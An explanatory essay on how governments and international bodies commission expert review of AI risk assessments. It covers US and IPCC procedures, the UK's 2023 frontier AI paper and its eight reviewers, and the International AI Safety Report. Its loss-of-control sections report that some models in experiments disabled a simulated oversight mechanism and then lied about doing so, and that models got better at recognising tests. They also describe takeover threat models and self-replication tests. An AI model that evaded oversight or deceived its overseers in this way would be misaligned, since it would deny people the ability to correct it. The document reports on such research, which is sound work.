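# External expert review of government AI risk assessments and the advisory role of scientists

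## How outside experts review a government's assessment of AI risk

In a risk assessment, the authors describe what harm could occur, how likely and severe it would be, and how sure they are. Governments have long assessed the risks of chemicals, nuclear reactors and floods. Since 2023 they have also assessed the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. They might consider whether such a model makes it easier to break into computer networks, or whether people could one day be unable to stop it. Before publication, a government often sends the draft to external reviewers, experts outside the body that wrote it, who criticise it without becoming its authors. The British government did this in 2023, when it sent a paper on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to eight reviewers.

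Some of the harms in these documents have happened before, but others are speculative, meaning there is no record of past cases from which anyone could estimate their frequency. An insurer can price next year's house fire policies because it knows roughly how many houses burned last year. No such record exists for a lasting, large-scale loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The word "speculative" describes the evidence, so a speculative risk may be large or small.

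When governments can't estimate a risk by counting cases, they rely on expert opinion, especially where experts agree. A consensus is a statement that all or nearly all members of a group accept, which need not be each member's own best estimate. Suppose ten reviewers put the chance of a disaster anywhere from one in a thousand to one in three. All ten could sign the sentence "this possibility deserves serious research", and a minister who read only that sentence would not know how far apart their estimates were. The hard question about expert review of AI risk is how much weight to give such a sentence when there is no track record to test it against. Good procedure does not answer that question, but procedure does determine whether a reader can find out what the government asked the experts, what they replied, and what the government then did.

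### Why governments ask outsiders

The most obvious reason to use outside reviewers is that officials lack the expertise. Few ministries employ people who have trained a large AI model, and an open call for public comments does not fill the gap. Some of the most knowledgeable experts never answer such calls, according to the *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), the White House Office of Management and Budget's rules for US federal agencies. Outsiders can also be franker than colleagues, who have their careers inside the organisation to consider.

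The second motive for outside review is credibility. The US Environmental Protection Agency argues in *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) that the better a document's conclusions stand up to independent scrutiny, the more confidence the agency and the public can have in them. Agencies also seek credibility out of self-interest. The Office of Management and Budget expects a fair and rigorous review to make courts and legislators less inclined to overturn an agency's decisions.

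Outside review can also protect an assessment from political pressure, because scientists who saw the earlier draft could object if a minister tried to have a finding softened. This is the least secure benefit of review, because the people who might apply the pressure often choose the scientists.

### Two rulebooks

The US government had no common standard for when agencies needed peer review, or what kind, until the budget office issued its bulletin in December 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* reports that critics of the first proposal feared a centralised system inside the budget office would be open to political manipulation or to control by regulated industries. The final version gave agencies more discretion. Its lower tier requires review of "influential" scientific information, and its upper tier sets stricter requirements for highly influential scientific assessments.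 An assessment falls in the upper tier if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any one year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if it is of significant interest to several agencies. A federal assessment of advanced AI would probably fall in the upper tier on novelty alone.

The other rulebook comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science for 195 member states. The IPCC (2013) sets out how volunteer scientists draft its reports, how other scientists and governments review them, and how governments finally endorse them. The US rules suit an agency that writes its own assessment and then asks outsiders to critique it, while the IPCC's rules suit an assessment that outside scientists write from the start. Neither body wrote its rules for AI, but together the rules cover every step that a review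 of an AI risk assessment would need.

### The steps of a review

A review should begin with the charge, the written questions that a commissioning body puts to its reviewers. The Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to settle the charge before they choose reviewers, and to include both specific technical questions and a request for an overall judgement. Reviewers should separate scientific fact from professional judgement and check that the assessment makes its uncertainties clear. They should not advise on policy, including how much uncertainty is acceptable and how much precaution to build in. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to speculative risks, because deciding to include a scenario with no past cases is already partly a decision about precaution. Without a charge, reviewers comment on whatever interests them, and nobody can tell afterwards whether they approved of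 a chapter they didn't mention or simply hadn't looked at it.

Under the bulletin, agencies should choose reviewers first for expertise and then for balance, meaning a spread of respected scientific views rather than representation of each interest group. Agencies should also rotate reviewers to avoid relying on the same few people. For highly influential assessments, they must exclude their own employees, with one narrow exception for an indispensable scientist from another agency of the same department. The IPCC instead invites as wide a group of experts as it can find.

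The US government recently skipped outside review of a climate report. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists to write about the effects of greenhouse gases. Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Internal DOE Documents Confirm Climate Report Was Created to Justify Administration Policy* says that all of the report's reviewers were affiliated with the department that had commissioned it. The Union was a plaintiff in the lawsuit over the group, so it is not neutral, but it drew on documents that the government had handed over. One of the five scientists described the work in a newspaper as "peer-reviewed", according to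 E&E News' *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, but that term doesn't specify who the reviewers were.

Reviewers then declare their interests. The bulletin lists investments, employers, consulting work, appearances as an expert witness, and grants as interests for agencies to consider. It treats a research grant won in open competition as generally harmless and a consulting contract with the agency as a possible problem. If the only person with the necessary knowledge has a conflict, the agency should consider making the conflict public. This situation is common in AI because many of the people who know the most capable models best work for the companies that sell them. A government loses information if it excludes these people, but if it includes them without a declaration and their interests are discovered later, readers will discount even their sound comments.

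Reviewers need the draft, enough time, and the material behind it. For highly influential assessments, US agencies must supply background on the key studies and models, which is more than many journals give their referees. The IPCC normally allows eight weeks for expert review, and at least six unless its member governments decide otherwise. The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to seek review early, while they can still change their choice of data or model and before they become attached to one approach. Reviewers who get only a finished text and a few days can correct sentences but cannot check whether the underlying calculation is right.

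Reviewers either send separate letters or meet as a panel. Letters are quicker, but the bulletin favors panels where time and money allow, because members learn from each other. The IPCC uses written comments in two rounds. Experts review the first draft, and then governments and experts review the revised one, so reviewers can repeat an objection that was ignored the first time. The first draft of the special report on cities, out for review from October to December 2025, drew more than 32,000 comments from 1,365 registered reviewers, by the IPCC's count, or about 23 each. This is far larger than any national government's review. A typical US review has between a few and about a dozen reviewers. The IPCC's figure measures participation, and a reader would have to go through the authors' replies to learn how many of the comments changed anything.

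The response to comments records which review comments the authors accepted or rejected, and why. It is probably the most informative document a review produces. For a highly influential assessment, a US agency must explain in writing where it agrees and disagrees with the reviewers, what it has done or will do about their points, and why it thinks that is enough. For the lower tier, the bulletin only recommends such a response. Without one, authors can ignore an inconvenient criticism without anyone outside knowing.

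Authors who respond to reviews in writing are still judging criticism of their own work. The IPCC therefore appoints two to four review editors for each chapter, who cannot be authors or reviewers of that chapter. They check that every substantive comment gets proper consideration, advise the authors on controversies, and submit a written report. For the cities report, they sat in while the authors worked through the first round of comments, according to the IPCC's *Third Lead Author Meeting for the Special Report on Climate Change*. The US bulletin has no equivalent referee. Both sets of rules protect minority opinion. A US panel that reports as a group must include its dissenting views, and IPCC authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. For a speculative risk, the record of disagreement may matter more than the consensus text, since the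 range of opinion is much of what the experts have to offer.

Under the bulletin, an official must then sign off on the assessment. Reviewers have no veto, so a reviewer's name in the back of an assessment is not evidence that the reviewer agrees with it. Sign-off makes clear who is responsible, and without it a government can present a political choice as something the scientists decided. IPCC governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without debating the wording, but approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while the lead scientists check it against the chapters. The scholarly chapter *Politics of approval* describes the approval session as the place where political struggle over the IPCC's work is most visible, because sentences from the summary are reused in speeches and negotiations.

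The last step is to publish the record of the review along with the report. If a government publishes only the finished assessment, the public has to take the quality of the review on trust. US agencies must post the charge, the reviewers' names, their report and any agency response, but need not reveal who made which comment. The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential during the work, then releases them with all comments and replies. It also has a procedure for correcting mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It adopted this procedure in 2011, after a false claim about Himalayan glaciers had led it to invite an outside inquiry by the world's science academies. Hicks and Ward describe how the inquiry affected the IPCC's procedures.

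### How far the US rules bind

The bulletin is still in use. The EPA reported in January 2026 that it complies partly by publishing an agenda of planned and current reviews and a yearly list of completed ones. Other agencies can comply while doing very little, because each largely decides for itself whether its information is influential, and no outsider checks that decision. EBSA, the Labor Department's benefits agency, stated in its *FY 2025 Report pursuant to the Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* that it produces no influential information, so it has no reviews to announce. That may well be correct for an office that supervises pension plans.

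Agencies can also decide that earlier reviews were enough. When the EPA revised its risk calculation for formaldehyde, it invited public comments until February 2026 but ruled out a new peer review because it said the revision carried out what earlier reviewers had recommended. The rules permit this, though a new review would be a useful check on whether the agency had understood those reviewers correctly. An agency head may also waive or defer the requirements for a compelling reason, and certain national security information is exempt, which could exclude much of any AI assessment that deals with weapons or cyberattacks. Nobody can sue under the bulletin itself. These limits may help explain why, in 2019, more than fourteen years after issuing the bulletin, the budget office found that many agencies still lacked "robust peer review mechanisms", according to Government Executive (2019).

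In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on federal science that bears directly on speculative risks, which the Federal Register published as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It includes "unbiased peer review" among its nine standards. It also tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. Toxicologists can often say which scenarios are highly unlikely for a chemical, but experts disagree about which are highly unlikely for loss of control over AI. Whoever applies the rule to that risk therefore has to take a side first. At each agency, a senior appointee runs the process for handling alleged violations and may consult officials with scientific expertise but does not have to.

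### Four things an expert can control

Commenting on a draft gives scientists less control over the text than any other way of taking part. External reviewers control only their own comments, and the government decides everything else, including whether to ignore those comments.

Scientists who write the assessment control its wording, at least until governments ask for changes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, which works this way and borrows some of its principles from the IPCC. According to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the report also has an expert panel of 32 members, most of them nominated by national governments, who advise on its content. The term "expert panel" covers any group of named experts appointed to review, write or advise, so it does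 not specify what the members can do.

European Union law gives a scientific panel of experts the power to formally warn the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, about a model's risk. The Commission decides how to respond to these warnings, which the law calls qualified alerts.

Other scientists advise a minister or official in person. They have no power or control over any document, but they may be in the room when the decision is made, which reviewers almost never are. Private advice is fast and can be blunt, but it usually leaves no written charge, comments or response that others can examine.

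Governments do not always label these roles accurately, and in the United States the label has legal consequences. The administration argued that the law on federal advisory committees did not apply to the Energy Department's five climate scientists, who had written a report. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the law did apply, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The judge's reason, quoted by E&E News, was that the group had gone beyond exchanging facts and given the department substantive policy advice.

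## The British government's 2023 paper on frontier AI and its eight reviewers

In October 2023, the British government thanked eight outside experts for commenting on a paper about AI risk. It added that the paper was neither government policy nor a statement of the experts' views. That disclaimer appears to be accurate, and it is most of what the government has published about the review.

The UK government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* in 2023 as background reading for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the first global summit on the subject. In about 25 pages, the paper describes what the most capable models could do at the time, how they might improve, and what harm they could cause. It is subtitled "on the need for further research into AI risk" and states that it concentrates on evidence for risks. It is therefore best read as an argument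 for more research, which many sceptics could accept. It gives no numerical probability for any of the harms.

The government published two annexes with the paper. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific questions, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Annex B, on security threats up to 2025, drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. Outsiders cannot normally check such assessments.

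### Who the reviewers were

| Reviewer | Field | Employer in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning, the method behind today's AI models | Université de Montréal and Mila, a research institute |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend | Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded |
| Arvind Narayanan | Computer science, including inflated claims about AI | Princeton University |
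| John McDermid | Safety engineering | University of York |
| Sara Hooker | Machine learning, including how models fail | Cohere For AI, the research lab of the company Cohere |
| William Isaac | Ethics and social effects of AI | Google DeepMind |
| Irene Solaiman | AI policy and the release of models | Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models |
| Alexander Babuta | AI and national security | Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI |

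The eight reviewers held very different views on catastrophic risk. In April 2023, Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and Bengio had signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Narayanan had co-written a reply to the statement questioning the urgency, and has since argued that nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to base policy on them. Hooker, Isaac and Solaiman had worked mostly on the failings and social effects of existing systems, Babuta on security, and McDermid on how engineers show that a machine is safe enough to use. The British government chose well by the US standard of balance in scientific views, but less broadly by discipline. The paper covers lost jobs and biological weapons, but the panel included no labour economist and no biologist.

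Five of the eight external reviewers had ties to AI companies or the government, which limited their independence. Three worked for AI companies, and the paper covers matters that affected their employers, including market concentration, weak incentives to invest in safety, and the open release of models. Two others, Bengio and Christiano, sat on the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. In September 2023 the government named Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit, as the board's vice chair. McDermid also contributed to Annex A. These connections don't show that any reviewer slanted their comments, but the government printed the eight names without employers or posts, so readers had to find the connections themselves.

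The paper also cites several of its own reviewers, including Hooker on bias, Solaiman on social impact, Narayanan on social media and Bengio on catastrophic risk. This is hard to avoid in a small field. Scientists are good at spotting misreadings of their own work but are less likely to object when a paper gives it too much weight.

### What the government published about the review

The US and IPCC rules did not bind the British government, but they are a useful measure of how much of the process outsiders can see. On the publication page for *Frontier AI* (2023), the government lists the paper, its annexes and the eight reviewers' names. It does not include the reviewers' instructions, so nobody outside knows whether it asked Narayanan to check the pages on loss of control, or Christiano the pages on bias. It also does not explain how it chose the reviewers, what interests they declared,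 how long they had, or whether they met as a panel. Time may well have been short, since the Government Office for Science thanked the contributors to Annex A for working "often with unreasonable deadlines". The page includes neither the reviewers' comments nor a response to them.

Narayanan, Hooker and Solaiman do not seem to have said publicly what changes they asked for or what they disliked in the final paper, so the effect of the review is unknown. The reviewers may have rewritten the argument about loss of control or just corrected a few references.

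According to the disclaimer, the panel "only provided comments for consideration". This protected the reviewers, because no text on catastrophic risk could have represented the views of both Christiano and Narayanan. It also left no one clearly responsible for the paper, which names no author. Even on the day of publication, attributions differed. The headline of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* credits the Government Office for Science, while one of the scientists quoted underneath credits the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A US agency would have needed an official to take responsibility for a highly influential assessment. In the UK government's press release, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the publication was the first time any country had formally summarised the risks of AI. Ministers seem to have wanted the paper to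 have official standing without committing themselves to its contents.

The paper's introduction emphasises that "the overarching risk is a loss of trust" in AI, which would deny future generations its benefits. This is an odd risk to rank first in a paper that goes on to discuss chemical weapons and permanent loss of control, and it reads more like a minister's worry than a scientist's. Without the reviewers' comments, readers can't tell whether some of the eight objected and the government overruled them, or whether none objected.

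### How the paper words loss of control

The UK government's *Frontier AI* has three pages on loss of control, and it describes two ways this could happen. In a gradual handover, people would give AI systems more and more decisions because the systems were cheaper or better, or because competitors were doing the same, until taking back control became too difficult. In an active takeover, an AI system would work to gain influence and reduce human control. It would need the disposition to do this, either because someone had instructed it to or because it had acquired goals its developers did not intend. It would also need the ability to succeed against countermeasures.

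The paper cites some everyday evidence that people are handing control to AI. In a Deloitte survey, 43% of people who had used generative AI wrongly believed that its output was always factually correct, which is directly relevant to whether people will rely on AI too much. The medical examples are weaker. To support a claim that algorithms have misdiagnosed patients, the paper cites an article about how IBM's Watson overpromised and underdelivered in health care. Poor performance is a different problem from people being unable to stop an AI system.

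The paper's evidence on the risk of an AI takeover came from laboratories and online studies. Researchers had seen AI systems pursue unintended goals in experiments. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. ARC Evals, a team within Christiano's own organisation, had tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) could copy themselves and survive online. None could, though they managed some of the component tasks. The paper concluded that the capabilities of 2023 were not enough to pose a significant risk, and that a catastrophe would require AI systems to have some control over things like military or financial systems. It said this "remains a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk."

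"Hypothetical", like "speculative", correctly describes the evidence, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean "improbable". "Hotly disputed" describes the state of opinion, so a reader needs to know whose opinion it refers to.

The paper makes two statements about what "many experts" thought of the risk of losing control of AI. The first is that many thought the likelihood very low, and that some argued a focus on the risk distracted from present harms. The second is that many were concerned that loss of control was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. The note to the first statement cites only a 2023 opinion article by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The article supports the point about distraction, but it doesn't show that many experts thought the likelihood very low, because it gives the views of two people who had not surveyed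 anyone's estimates. The note to the second statement offers stronger evidence. It names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and cites the extinction statement, whose signatories included more than 100 AI professors and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. This shows that many experts were worried about extinction, but the extinction statement doesn't mention loss of control or give a probability. Bengio was also reviewing the draft of the paper that named him as evidence of expert concern.

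The two groups of experts could overlap. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% might call that very low and still find it alarming. The paper contrasted "many experts" with "many experts", which made the disagreement look like one between two camps, when part of it may have been about how small a chance is worth worrying about.

A third claim of this kind goes further than its sources. The paper states that many researchers, "if not most", did not expect AI to match human performance generally within twenty years and did not agree that it was a concern. It cites an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus and a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, who had split almost evenly over the importance of human-level AI. The paper reports surveys about when such AI might arrive much more carefully, giving the number of respondents and response rates of 17 to 20%. The government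 could also have asked its eight reviewers for estimates on loss of control and reported how many declined to give one.

### How Annex A reports its experts

The Government Office for Science had more time and more people to consult. Between April and September 2023, its staff read the literature and spoke to more than 50 experts, some of whom also attended workshops or commented on drafts. They then wrote five scenarios for 2030, with advice from over 30 experts and several departments, by combining uncertainties about capability, access, safety, use and international politics. In one, freely available AI agents enable a wave of attacks. In another, AI falls short of investors' expectations. The scenarios, which should not be treated as forecasts, leave out any largely benign future and any new government intervention because the staff wanted policymakers to test their own plans against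 them.

Annex A discloses more about its sources than the main paper does. It names 50 people with their posts, seven of them at Google DeepMind, and warns that many of those predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it. The experts' estimated dates ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, but the experts were not a representative sample, according to a note.

The office was less careful about existential risk, by which it meant human extinction or the collapse of society. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future AI, a standard that is very easy to meet. It then reported that many experts considered the likelihood very low and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. That sentence has no note and no number, so "many" could mean ten of the people consulted, forty-five of them, or experts the office never spoke to.

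In the executive summary, "very low likelihood" became "highly unlikely". The annex ends with the scale that British intelligence analysts use for such phrases, on which "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20% and "remote chance" means 0 to 5%. Read literally, the summary therefore states that many experts put the chance of extinction or collapse at 10 to 20%. The office can hardly have meant that, and the experts may never have used the phrase. A reviewer would probably catch this sort of slip if the charge included a question about how the draft expressed uncertainty.

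From about the eightieth note onwards, the note numbers in the online text run one ahead of the reference list. The note on experts worried about neglect of more immediate risks therefore leads to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The intended source was the same article by Bender and Hanna, so one opinion piece represents much of the sceptical side in both documents.

### Reactions and replies

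The Science Media Centre, a British charity that supplies journalists with comments from scientists, collected reactions to the papers and to a speech by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on the same day. Several were favourable. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, thought the reports summarised the literature well, though she had been consulted for Annex A. The government had also drawn on a report by Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at Birmingham, who considered the risks "not over-hyped" and argued that governments should not wait for evidence of harm.

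Readers disagreed about how alarming the main paper was. Stuart Armstrong, whose company worked on AI alignment, read it as making the bold claim that AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. A forum post that week, *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper*, called it a pretty good primer and noted that it often described catastrophic risk as controversial. The forum post describes the paper more accurately. The paper had so many hedges and so few numbers that readers could find support for whatever they already thought.

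Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath objected to the idea of an existential threat altogether. The government cited his research on the limits of language models but did not adopt his conclusion that such models could be used without fear of hidden dangerous abilities. That omission was defensible, because a study of 2023 models can't establish what later models will do. Rashik Parmar, head of the professional body BCS, pointed to an open letter in which more than 1,300 technologists and leaders called AI a force for good rather than an existential threat. Like the extinction statement, the letter shows that many people held a view, but it is little help in estimating the probability of such a threat.

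Other critics complained about gaps. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved to see near-term harms covered but called the lack of attention to AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". The main paper uses climate change mostly as an analogy, and Annex A mentions AI's energy needs only in passing. Kieran Zucker of Leeds noted that the focus on frontier AI excluded the more specialised systems that companies were already selling, which often had the same problems.

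The most common complaint about the summit was that it focused on long-term risks. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024) reported criticism that it had neglected the ways AI was already disrupting society. The CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* described the focus as controversial but judged the summit a substantive contribution. Clifford answered part of the complaint before a committee of MPs, arguing, according to the UK Parliament transcript, that biased AI was itself a safety risk because the systems would spread into all social and economic life. The complaint is weak as a criticism of the discussion paper, which gives about three pages each to social harms, deliberate misuse and loss of control.

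Direct criticism of the eight reviewers is hard to find, but several scientists objected to the government's choice of advisers in general. Liakata wanted more academics from language technology and social science. Sanjay Modgil of King's College London hoped the government would look beyond technologists to philosophers and political scientists. His colleague Mike Cook saw the influence of private companies in the government's messaging. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, Peta Masters suspected the leading developers of exaggerating both the power and the dangers of their products to stay in charge of decisions. The paper offers some evidence against company influence, since it warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety and of market power in a few hands, which those companies would not obviously want in print. The government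 has not explained why it chose these eight people, which it would have needed to do to answer the complaint about disciplines.

### What has dated

Many of the paper's statements about AI are now out of date. It was accurate in late 2023 to say that AI agents failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops, but by late 2026 agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Annex A records that models sometimes failed at very simple mathematics, but AI has since solved some of the field's most famous open problems. The disappointing scenario for 2030, in which AI still struggles with complex reasoning and tasks of several steps, has been wrong for some time. The paper's forecast of rapid progress for several more years was correct. The argument about a catastrophic loss of control remains unsettled.

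The government has left the 2023 text in place. The only change it lists on the publication page is a longer report on the scenarios, added in April 2025. It had already changed its approach at Bletchley, where it commissioned the international scientific report that Bengio went on to lead.

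## International reports written by scientists for governments

The eight scientists who reviewed the British government's 2023 paper could comment on the text, but the government had the final say over its wording. At the Bletchley Park summit, the countries present agreed to support an assessment written by scientists, with governments as commenters. This became the International AI Safety Report, which has appeared in two full editions. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body of scientists who write their own text, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, one of the eight reviewers in 2023, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

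Scientists who write a report for governments have to decide what to publish when they disagree with each other. When a risk has no past cases to study, that decision determines much of what a government can learn from the report.

### Who has the last word on the International AI Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, sets out the rules for the report, which give most of the power to one person.

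| Role | Who they are | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Decides the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording |
| Writing group | Researchers whom the chair appoints | Draft the text |
| Senior advisers | Researchers whom the chair appoints | Give the writers direction and advice |
| Expert Advisory Panel | People nominated by governments and international organisations | Comment on drafts, and have a differing view noted |
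| Secretariat | Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and of Mila, the institute Bengio founded | Collates the panel's comments, coordinates edits and advises the chair |

The chair and the secretariat must first try to reach consensus among the government nominees. If that fails, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. They cannot remove a sentence, whereas governments can do so when they go through an IPCC summary line by line. Writers and senior advisers have no right under the rules to have their dissent noted, although they are more likely than the nominees to have done the research in question.

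The principles also require the report to state where experts agree, and "where and why" they disagree. It must be open about contributors' interests and must not recommend policies. The detailed rules on roles and disputes cover only the interim report and the first full edition, and the government said it should review them before any further report. The second edition kept the basic structure of a chair with "ultimate responsibility" and a government-nominated panel that gives technical feedback.

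Some of the nominees are experts only in a loose sense. In July 2025, those listed in the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* included a Turkish director general for foreign relations, the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure, a Sony executive and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The second edition counts the nominees among its "over 100 independent experts", but a serving official is not independent of the government that sent them. This would be a serious flaw if the nominees controlled the text, but they don't, so it mainly makes the number of experts less impressive.

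*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, describes a two-stage review. Outside specialists read early drafts in their own subjects. The government nominees, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then read the whole draft. The acknowledgements list 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 individuals as reviewers, compared with eight for the British paper. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". Unlike the IPCC's rules, the report's rules do not require the writers to publish the comments or a response. OpenAI, for instance, reviewed a draft of the report, which discusses worrying behaviour by OpenAI's models, and outsiders cannot see what changes the company requested or which ones the writers made.

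### From the interim report to the second edition

An interim report came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The UK government described it as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". According to the report, a wide range of futures seemed possible.

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 and had 96 contributors. Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it covered bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the environment. The contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". According to a disclaimer, the text did not represent the views of any particular writer or of the chair, who had the final say over its wording.

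The writers stopped work on this edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month, before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a chair's note explaining that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The note is to his credit, and it also shows that an expectation about AI can be wrong even when many well-informed people share it.

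Bengio published updates between editions because the "field of AI is moving too quickly for a single yearly publication," as he wrote in the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). That update appeared in October and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) followed a month later and covered safeguards and risk management.

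The second full edition, published in February 2026, is narrower than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is highest, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, were going to cover the broader effects of AI. The choice is reasonable, but it means the report now concentrates on the areas where expert judgement is hardest to check.

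### Two ways to report a disagreement

Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about both the likelihood and the severity of loss of control. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider them implausible because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the first view and four for the second, a clear improvement on the British paper of 2023, which cited one opinion article for the sceptical view it attributed to "many experts". They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where companies and governments will use them.

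Their conclusion is weaker. They write that loss of control can "therefore" be understood as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but ...". But someone confident that the probability is close to zero does not think the likelihood is uncertain. The sentence turns a disagreement between two groups into a moderate position that neither may hold. The passage also doesn't indicate how large the groups are, since "some" and "others" could describe an even split or a few dissenters.

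The passage on jobs is more useful because it lets a minister see what economists disagree about. Some economists predict modest effects with little change in overall employment. Others argue that wages and employment will fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. Bengio and colleagues trace part of this dispute to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear. An economist in either group could accept the other group's conclusion if they accepted its assumptions.

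National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, though other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online marketplace had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Anyone can follow such figures from year to year to see which economists' predictions are more accurate.

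For loss of control, the nearest equivalent in February 2026 was a set of laboratory results. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when someone was testing them. Bengio and colleagues considered this evidence of early, relevant abilities, but judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. They found too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour would become a real danger as models improved.

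### Why 30 nations became 29

The January 2025 edition lists nominees from 30 countries, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The United States still had a nominee from the same department in July 2025. The February 2026 edition lists nominees from the other 29 countries but none from the United States.

The report does not draw attention to this. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the correct number of countries, 29, on Bengio's website, but the report refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". That total includes the UN, the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Someone reading quickly would probably take it to mean more than 30 countries.

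When the report was published, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's request for comment. American officials may have objected to something in the text, or they may have declined as part of a general withdrawal from international agreements, since the country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

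The withdrawal probably made little difference to the science. Researchers at American universities still helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. The other 29 governments had not endorsed the findings either. They had nominated people to comment on the report, and its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent their views. The loss was political, because the country that is home to most of the leading AI companies no longer wanted its name on the document.

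### How the UN panel came about

The UN panel has a broader mandate and a more formal origin. The General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, for presentation at a new UN forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It may also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. It does not cover military uses of AI and may not prescribe policy.

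More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a list chosen for expertise and for balance of region, gender and discipline, with no more than two people of any nationality. The Assembly voted to approve the members in February 2026, and Guterres hoped that all countries could now discuss AI "on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026). The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

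Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, but some work for AI companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) named Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government, and separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. The proposal would have allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The UN's choice gives the panel direct knowledge of how companies build these systems but somewhat weakens its claim to independence.

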